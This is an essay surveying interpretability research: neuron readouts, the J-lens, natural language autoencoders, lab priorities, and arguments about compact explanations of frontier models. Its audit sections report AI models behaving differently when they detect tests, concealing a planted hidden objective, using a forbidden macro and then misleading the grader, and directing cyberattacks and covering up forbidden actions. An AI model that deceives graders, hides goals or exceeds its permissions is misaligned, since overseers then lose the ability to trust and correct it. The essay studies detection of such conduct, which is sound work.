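Goodfire's detection test starts from the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap focus on what the neuron then adds to the model's output. They examine this with the *J-lens*, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

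Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves in response. They average the responses over many positions and prompts to get a matrix J, which gives the layer's typical influence on the output. They then multiply by the matrix U that turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens:

readout = U J v

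For a neuron, v is the direction it writes, reversed if its activation is negative. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron contributes. *An exploration of the j lens* explains that averaging should cancel effects specific to one context and leave the stable ones. But averaging can hide a neuron whose output matters only in unusual contexts. A list of words may also poorly describe a neuron that mainly directs attention or tracks a quantity.

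Using this readout, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated subjects under this measure. The "John" neuron fires on both password cracking and theology, but it counts as clean because it contributes only one name. Having a single output helps when tracing a circuit, because later layers receive only what the neuron writes, but anyone using the neuron to detect discussions of password cracking would get false alarms from theology.

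Researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers to check whether representations change between layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so neurons in different layers may be directly comparable.

As earlier work had suggested, researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person can interpret them individually. But explaining even one fact may require listing many neurons, and editing only a few may leave the model's answer unchanged.

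In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons, so nobody had to train a dictionary or collect labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

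Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. In another experiment, the researchers examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped the researchers see how.

### From readable neurons to a complete account

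Even if every neuron had a short, accurate description, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. In the small network that adds by rotation, for example, a simple formula described most of the neurons, but the explanation of the network was the method of addition that those neurons carried out together.

The same problem arises in a production model, in how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Tigges and colleagues note that the neuron approach could fail if the meaningful units are groups of neurons or shapes in activation space. Their results count against the strongest version of that worry, but even when individual units are readable, a higher-level account can be simpler. Haiku's features for the character count were easy to label, yet the curves gave a shorter explanation.

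The connections between neurons also remain hard to interpret. If two successive layers each have 320 important neurons at a token, there are 102,400 possible direct connections between them. Even if each neuron were easy to interpret, interference weights would remain, because the 459,000 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 share a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether descriptions of neurons hold up on unusual text. The post suggests trying patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, strings of random words, jailbreaks, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely. These are the inputs on which safety researchers most need an explanation, because ordinary experience with the model is a poor guide to them. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict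 the model's behavior better than "just reading the prompt". Goodfire's detection and simulation scores measure predictions about neurons, so a description could do well on both without helping anyone predict what the model will do next.

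## Use in safety audits and the laboratories' change of direction

Safety audits are a practical test of interpretability. Before releasing a model, an AI company looks for dangerous or dishonest behavior and tries to find the cause. Anthropic has published the most about using a model's internals for this work. In most of the cases it has described, the auditors used a direction in activation space, a few features, or a written description of the activations, and did not work out a circuit.

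### One direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's interpretability team begins its argument for pragmatic work with Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that audit, subtracting activations raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from zero to about 8 percent. The zero was misleading because Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

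Anthropic's researchers subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction they computed by running the model on two prompts and taking the difference in activations. According to Nanda, one prompt presented the situation as a test and the other as a conversation with a real user.

The intervention used only a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations. Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did not beat the steering vector, although researchers had built them partly to find cleaner directions for concepts. But the researchers in this case already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, so the result is weaker evidence about investigations in which nobody knows what to look for.

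The 8 percent figure could be wrong in either direction. The vector only partly removed Sonnet's awareness of being tested, so the true rate may be higher. Steering can also change a model's behavior in unrelated ways, and Google DeepMind's team considers it a core difficulty to distinguish these side effects from behavior the model had been hiding.

### A hidden objective

Auditors of a real model have no known answer to check their findings against. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer by training a model to have a secret objective and asking researchers who did not know the objective to discover it. Google DeepMind's team considers this a good test of whether interpretability helps researchers understand a model.

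The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The list included a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

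Google DeepMind's team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

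In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with an autoencoder trained only on generic text. They ran the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the published game. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition. They contained features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for the idea connecting them.

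Agents equipped with a new method, described below, could succeed without access to the training data. But agents could also do well without looking inside the model. When they could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, they typically found those documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and spent their time searching data from those stages.

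### Descriptions in ordinary language

The new method is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a list of feature strengths, while an NLA compresses it into a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes

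loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

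Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always predicted it would score 0. The two models were first trained on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could learn a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

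False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often mention details that are not in the model's input text, such as a different king from the right dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim that recurs over several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, because they had no independent record of the model's thinking to check other claims against.

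NLAs still helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The audit traced the fault to its likely cause without explaining how the model's computation produced it.

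In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a small script) after being told not to, then added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, although the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone.

The team also used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if any NLA description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The scores rose when the researchers steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. The researchers recommend using the scores only for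 comparisons, since a score of 20 percent does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

### Circuit-level evidence in an audit

One investigation of Opus 4.6 did use an attribution graph. The auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It might have been deliberately deceptive, or it might have just relied on its own answer.

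The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later looked back at that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph built from sparse-autoencoder features also suggested that Opus had calculated the answer early and returned to it later. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

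This graph covers a safety-relevant action by a frontier model, which the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku could not do. But its role was limited to confirming, in one transcript, a hypothesis that came from the NLA. It estimates effects from gradients, which is weaker evidence than changing the features and observing the answer. It also gives more evidence about where the answer came from than about why Opus failed to report the conflict.

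Anthropic had come closer to a mechanism in November 2025, in an informal research update on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. Anthropic found that features for detecting harm and features for refusal interact inside attention heads, which stops those heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

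In this study, an explanation of how the model's parts interact led to a specific intervention, which mostly worked. The behavior matters for safety because a model that quietly gives wrong answers could also do so for worse reasons. But the study was not an audit of a new model, and two-choice questions make it unusually easy to see which part of the input a model uses to answer.

Features may also have contributed indirectly to the NLA results. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias in the hidden-objective model, in a layer just before the midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA at that layer, and its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Without the earlier result, an auditor might have picked the wrong layer.

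### What an NLA leaves out

An NLA describes what an activation contains at one point in a model. It does not show the algorithm that produced that content or how later layers use it. The verbalizer is also a large language model that nobody fully understands, and it might describe things that are not in the activation. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has less room for this error because it performs much simpler operations.

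Editing the descriptions provides some check on this. Opus 4.6 completes the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", as Haiku does, and NLA descriptions at the line break mention rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then turned both versions back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference, it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. This extends the finding about planned rhymes to a much more capable model, but it doesn't trace how the planned word influences the middle of the line, as the earlier attribution graph did.

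NLAs may also miss some kinds of information. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior might be unable to describe the trigger, even if a mechanistic method could detect it. NLAs also take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each activation then requires about 500 tokens of text, so auditors can read only parts of a long transcript.

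### The global workspace paper

The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, serves a similar purpose by listing the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues used it to argue that language models have something that works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate systems, and only a small selection of information becomes available to all of them. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

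They define the *J-space* as all the activations that a sum of a few J-lens directions can produce. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space part of the activations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. This result comes from intervention and applies to the whole model, but it concerns the role of a class of representations rather than the steps of any particular computation.

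In safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" when the model's text contained nothing similar. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes indicated that the model had recognized a test. Ablating those representations could bring out malicious behavior, much as the steering vector had in Sonnet 4.5. In the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

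An auditor who sees "leverage" can tell that the concept is available to the model but not how the model will use it. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An October 2026 update from Anthropic describes an improved version, which groups similar activations and discards the groups with poor readings. This version shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but it still gives a list of words for each layer.

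### Two teams change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on December 1, 2025. One reason it gave was that models now showed behavior worth studying, such as scheming and awareness of tests, and that researchers had learned to plant hidden goals in models so that they could check their conclusions. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, "from both us and others", and listed five obstacles to it. It said the strongest argument, however, was that the new approach seemed likely to have an impact.

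The team is skeptical of long projects without clear milestones, and would prefer short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away. It advises researchers to start with the simplest tools, such as prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those have failed.

Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on the long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

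Lindsey argues that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking", which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

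Such methods are not yet routine in every investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR each wrote a long report on the incident, and *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of interpretability in either.

Anthropic's new agenda still includes basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction, and the team kept publishing component-level work while its priorities changed. In May 2026, an update from Anthropic used connections between features to predict which features would steer a model. In August, Transformer Circuits Thread published the study of interference weights, which opens with the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. The study examined a one-layer network, which is so much simpler than Mythos 5.2 that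 the original goal still seems far off.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI does research on sparse models, but it also uses a much simpler tool, *activation probes*, to monitor its own systems. These are small classifiers that read a model's activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first of four automated layers. The second layer is a model that reviews what the monitored system has done. A probe can raise an alarm without anyone knowing how the model computes the signal it detects.

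Goodfire has not announced a move away from ambitious work. In 2026 it published its decomposition of a complete small language model and its study of neurons, and in October of that year Cammarata wrote that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better than we thought". But Goodfire's applied work also relies on probes. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies cheating on a task and that probes can detect this signal as a model works.

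### Does a change of priorities mean failure?

The two best-known teams gave reasons for moving away from ambitious interpretability that differ in how strongly they suggest it failed. Only disappointing results count directly against the program. An urgent need can justify moving researchers from a project that is going well, if its results would come too late. A new opportunity makes the alternative more valuable without reducing the value of the original project.

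Google DeepMind explicitly gave disappointment as one reason for its decision, so the decision is some evidence of failure. It draws its most detailed example from its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's decomposition of a language model and the main studies of neurons appeared after the announcement, too late for the team to consider. The team also generally prefers short feedback loops, which would have counted against the ambitious program at almost any stage before it could solve practical problems.

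Lindsey's opening reasons are about need, so Anthropic's change is weaker evidence that the methods had stopped improving. It is stronger evidence about how long full understanding will take, because this team produced the attribution graphs and the study of line breaks and knows better than outsiders how quickly such work was advancing. If its members had expected a nearly complete account of a frontier model within 18 months, they would have had little reason to shift toward other work aimed at the same period. The change therefore suggests that they expect full understanding to take longer, which is compatible with steady progress.

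The audits are more direct evidence on this question than the announcements. Anthropic's researchers had the models, dictionaries and expertise to use circuits, but in the audits described here they mostly chose steering vectors and NLAs, and used an attribution graph to check an explanation they already had. Their choices are good evidence that circuit tracing had no general advantage over simpler methods for auditing frontier models by 2026. Part of the reason may be time, since auditors work to a release schedule and a graph covers only one prompt. Circuit tracing could be too slow for audits and still be getting closer to a full explanation. Goodfire's continued investment, likewise, does not show that its own ambitious work will succeed.

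## Whether frontier behavior has a compact mechanistic description

Slow progress on frontier models could mean that the methods are still immature. It could also mean that no faithful explanation of such a model is short enough to use. That depends on what the explanation has to cover, and people in this debate often run three questions together:

- *The whole model*: is there a short description of everything it computes?
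- *Each behavior*: is there a short description of how it does one particular thing, such as adding two numbers?
- *Any given question*: is there a short way to find out, for instance, whether the model would ever leak a password?

Whether a system has a short description is a separate question from whether people can easily answer questions about it. A telephone directory has no short description, because nobody can deduce one person's number from another's, but anyone can explain how it works and look up a name in seconds. The rules of chess fit on a page, but they give no quick way to work out whether White can force a win.

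In information theory, the *description length* of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it. No general procedure can calculate this number. Writing a short description proves that one exists, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that none does, so the case against a short description has to be indirect.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the best-known case for "no" in their AI Frontiers article. Its premises are roughly these:

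1. A frontier model is a complex system, with huge numbers of components and countless weak connections between them. Scientists study such systems through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow individual molecules.
2. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte.
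3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job.
4. Shortening an explanation removes the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often the dangerous ones.

One analogy compares a model to a driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it. Sometimes the driver has a reason, such as a shady tree, but often the choice comes from too many small influences for the driver to name.

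The first premise is a good reason to look for larger units, but it does not rule out mechanisms. Weather forecasters use equations for pressure, wind and heat to describe how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Similarly, the shortest account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines uses curves instead of separate features. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, so part of the disagreement is about which units to study.

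The second premise sets a very low limit. Nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph, but engineers can divide one into parts, consult documentation, and understand it well enough to repair it.

The consequence in the third premise has partly come true. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. By that estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. This suggests that the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how complicated its skills are, although a smaller network is still not an explanation of them. Li found no such shrinkage for factual knowledge. Among 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models knew about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size.

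### How much a model has to store

Facts are the strongest argument against a short description of a whole model, because nobody can work them out from general principles. Someone who can tell that a university opened within a given 500-year period still needs about 9 more bits to identify the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits a model can hold. They trained models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to record them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store

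10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. By the same estimate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold over 140 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model.

The storage rate varies with the experiment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a trillion-parameter model 450 gigabytes. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits, or 98 gigabytes. All of these experiments used models far smaller than a trillion parameters and measured capacity under favorable conditions. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models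 stored only a twentieth as much about facts they had seen 100 times.

On the other hand, a trillion parameters may be an underestimate for the largest models. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so Li estimated them from how well the models answered 1,311 questions, many of them obscure. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as expected for an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters, although the 90 percent range runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A complete description of a frontier model would therefore likely take at least tens of gigabytes, and perhaps much more.

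Defenders of the ambitious program can reply that a model may recall many facts using only a few mechanisms. One procedure could retrieve the birthdays of all 20 million invented people. Researchers could explain that procedure and treat the birthdays as data, just as someone can explain how a telephone directory works without reciting it.

The results on ordinary text give this reply some support. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. In their own experiments, models memorized text until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they learned patterns that apply to many texts.

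But nobody has shown that the number of patterns is small. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found models that use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. They have also found many independent clusters of components that all do the same thing. The catalog may therefore contain a great many procedures as well as facts.

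Some items in the catalog could also matter a lot for safety. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular string of ten tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Recording the string takes about 166 bits, or one part in 12 billion of the 2 trillion bits above. An explanation that describes the lookup procedure but omits the catalog would miss the string.

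### How much an explanation has to cover

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate among researchers, is largely about whether an explanation can leave out rare cases, the subject of the fourth premise.

One side argued that an explanation of a large model has to capture about 99 percent of its performance, because the abilities that set it apart from weaker models account for so little of the loss. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation that recovered less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could leave out the abilities that make the newer model dangerous.

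A participant on the other side replied that the gist is often enough. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may lie mostly in a few crucial places where one is right and the other is wrong. An account of those places would be useful even if it left out thousands of dull rules about punctuation. But the participant agreed that the bar is much higher, perhaps 99.9 percent, for anyone who wants to list all of a model's features and show that none of them is deceptive.

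The best example either side offered was far below these figures. It described an attention head in GPT-2 as lowering the score of words the model is about to copy. That description accounted for 77 percent of the head's effect, and a more specific version for 30 to 40 percent.

The debate also produced an idea for testing whether a behavior has a short description without requiring one for the whole model. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model then made up 80 percent of the difference, the explanation would have captured most of what the large model's extra size contributed on that task.

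### Proofs that depend on understanding

The first commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that even one fully reliable answer requires checking the whole network for hidden structure. This applies more strongly to a claim that a model never deceives its users, because researchers would have to rule out every route to deception on every input. They need only a few successful interventions to show that Haiku can identify Texas before it names Austin.

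The commenter had once hoped that good arguments short of proof would be enough for questions like the second one, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about all of its behavior. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the approximately 16.8 million possible inputs.

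The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as it would to a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value. They wrote 102 kinds of proof and measured the length of each by the number of calculations needed to check it:

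| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | The division into separate paths for attending, copying and direct effects | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shortest group | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof is about 4 million times shorter than the brute-force proof because it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The explanation guarantees that if the network is right on all such inputs made from a sequence's numbers, it is right on the full sequence.

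The shortest proofs also treat the head's bias toward large numbers as a single simple pattern. They give better guarantees for networks that fit this pattern more closely, even among proofs of equal length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

The guarantee falls to 70 percent because the explanation covers only the main pattern in the weights and leaves out many small values with no known structure. These values do little harm in practice, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

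This problem could be severe in a deep network. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by 10 percent, the worst-case error would be about 117 times the original, even if real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Interference weights would add to the problem in a language model because they are numerous and have no useful pattern.

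A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to formalize, but there is no agreed formal definition of "does not deceive the user".

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a behavior has a short explanation, researchers might be unable to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that, for simple networks without attention, many versions of the search for circuits are NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. Some versions that require a circuit to work on every input, instead of just one, belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. For many versions, even finding an approximate answer is hard.

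Easier searches give weaker results, such as a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behavior and contains at least one part whose removal would stop it from doing so. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with six parts. A circuit with five of the parts is quasi-minimal, even though one of those five could reproduce the behavior alone.

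The weak standard is faster to meet. In a network with a million parts, a search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about 20 tests. Hadad and colleagues also describe a search that continues until no single part can be removed, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts, to around a trillion in this example. Even then, it might be possible to remove two parts of the resulting circuit together.

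The researchers' main advance was to use software that can prove statements about a network to find circuits that match it on every input within a small distance of chosen images. Earlier methods checked only a sample of those inputs, and tiny changes to an image could make the circuits they found stop matching the network. So far the researchers have applied this to standard vision networks, which are tiny compared with language models.

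These results are weaker evidence against the ambitious program than they may seem. They are worst-case results, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Researchers also don't need the smallest possible circuit to understand a behavior, since a circuit with a few unnecessary components could be just as informative if people can follow it.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

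*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is more troubling for the program because its networks are so small. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

ARC studied one task the longest. A network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest. ARC counts an explanation as good if someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from the weights, without just running the network on examples. It applies two tests:

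- *Comparison with sampling*: for the same amount of computing, the calculation should be at least as accurate as an estimate from random examples.
- *Surprise accounting*: researchers add up the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits it leaves unexplained. They fully understand the network if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it during training.

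The smallest network in this family has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions, each where the network follows a simple formula, and calculated the error rate almost exactly. The explanation took about 40 bits, and ARC considers it a full understanding. For a network with 32 parameters and 98.5 percent accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match sampling.

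The method failed on a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters because the network has too many regions to check one by one. This network takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC did find several understandable neurons, including some that track the largest number so far and one that tracks the largest number apart from a recent one. It used the idea to design a larger, 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99 percent. But it could not use these findings to calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers who took up the problem described more of the neurons, but their accounts were still long and incomplete.

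This network has a very short description, because its 432 weights fit on a sheet of paper. But ARC lacks a short way to get from those weights to an answer about the network's behavior. A compact description of a frontier model could have the same problem.

ARC argues that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for understanding language models completely, because large language models can easily do the tasks in the collection. That may overstate the connection, since a network with only 16 neurons has to compress its method, while a larger one may have room for a tidier method. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits when they made their sparse models wider, and Cammarata found more specific neurons in larger image classifiers. Some behaviors of a large model could therefore be easier to explain than this tiny network. But ARC's standard is much stricter than the ones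 researchers have applied to language models, and no circuit in a frontier model has come close to meeting it.

### Agents that sample and use tools

Most of these arguments treat a model as a fixed function from input to output. Potts relies on this in calling neural networks closed and deterministic. That is true of a single calculation of next-token probabilities, but an agent is much more open. It picks tokens partly at random, runs programs, reads web pages and adds the results to its own input, so its behavior depends on things outside its weights.

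This is less of a problem after a run has ended. If investigators have kept a full record, they know which tokens the system picked and what each tool returned. They can study one decision at a time, as Anthropic's auditors did when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged tool. A long run only gives them many more decisions to study.

Predicting a run in advance is much harder, because small errors add up. Suppose an explanation predicts each of an agent's choices correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that it predicts all of a 1,000-step run is

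0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A mechanistic description that predicts each step of an agent's behavior with 99 percent accuracy has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of predicting 1,000 steps in a row correctly, if its errors are independent. Many errors would not matter, since an agent can phrase a sentence differently and still do the same thing. But one different choice early on can send it to another website or plan.

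There may be no shortcut for some of these predictions. Computer scientists call a process *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it. If agents are like this, even a perfect account of the weights would not let researchers predict exactly what an agent will do next week. It might still support broader predictions, such as that the agent will not delete files unless asked. To support that prediction, researchers would need to explain the mechanism that keeps the agent from deleting files and show that it works whatever the tools return.

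### Explanations too long for a person

If a full account of a frontier model is too long for any person to use, AI systems might be able to use it instead. Suppose a description of a trillion-parameter model took up a thousandth of the 250 gigabytes its parameters can store. As plain text, it would run to about 40 million words. A person reading eight hours a day would need almost a year to read it and would forget most of it, but an AI system could search it to answer a question. AI agents already do part of this work by writing descriptions of individual neurons.

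Whether this would count as understanding depends partly on who has to understand. The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* described full human understanding as the ability to answer any question about a model "without just delegating to some other system". That definition excludes this arrangement. By the same standard, though, nobody fully understands a modern airliner, because engineers rely on colleagues, databases and simulations. People trust airliners because specialists can check each part.

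The more serious problem is trust, because an AI system that answers questions about another model could be mistaken or share that model's faults. If people can't check its answers, they have replaced one model they don't understand with another. It would be better if each answer came with evidence that is easier to check than to find. A compact proof is ideal, since a person only has to understand the claim and trust a simple program that checks the steps. For claims that nobody can prove, the system could propose an intervention or predict an unusual behavior, and people could test either on the model.

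The description would also have to be more useful than running the model. Ordinary testing works well for common behaviors but poorly for rare ones. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, testers need about 3 million runs without a failure. Estimating such low probabilities is one of the main intended uses of ARC's calculations. ARC hopes to produce these calculations with algorithms that work on large models, and it accepts that people may not be able to follow the results. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

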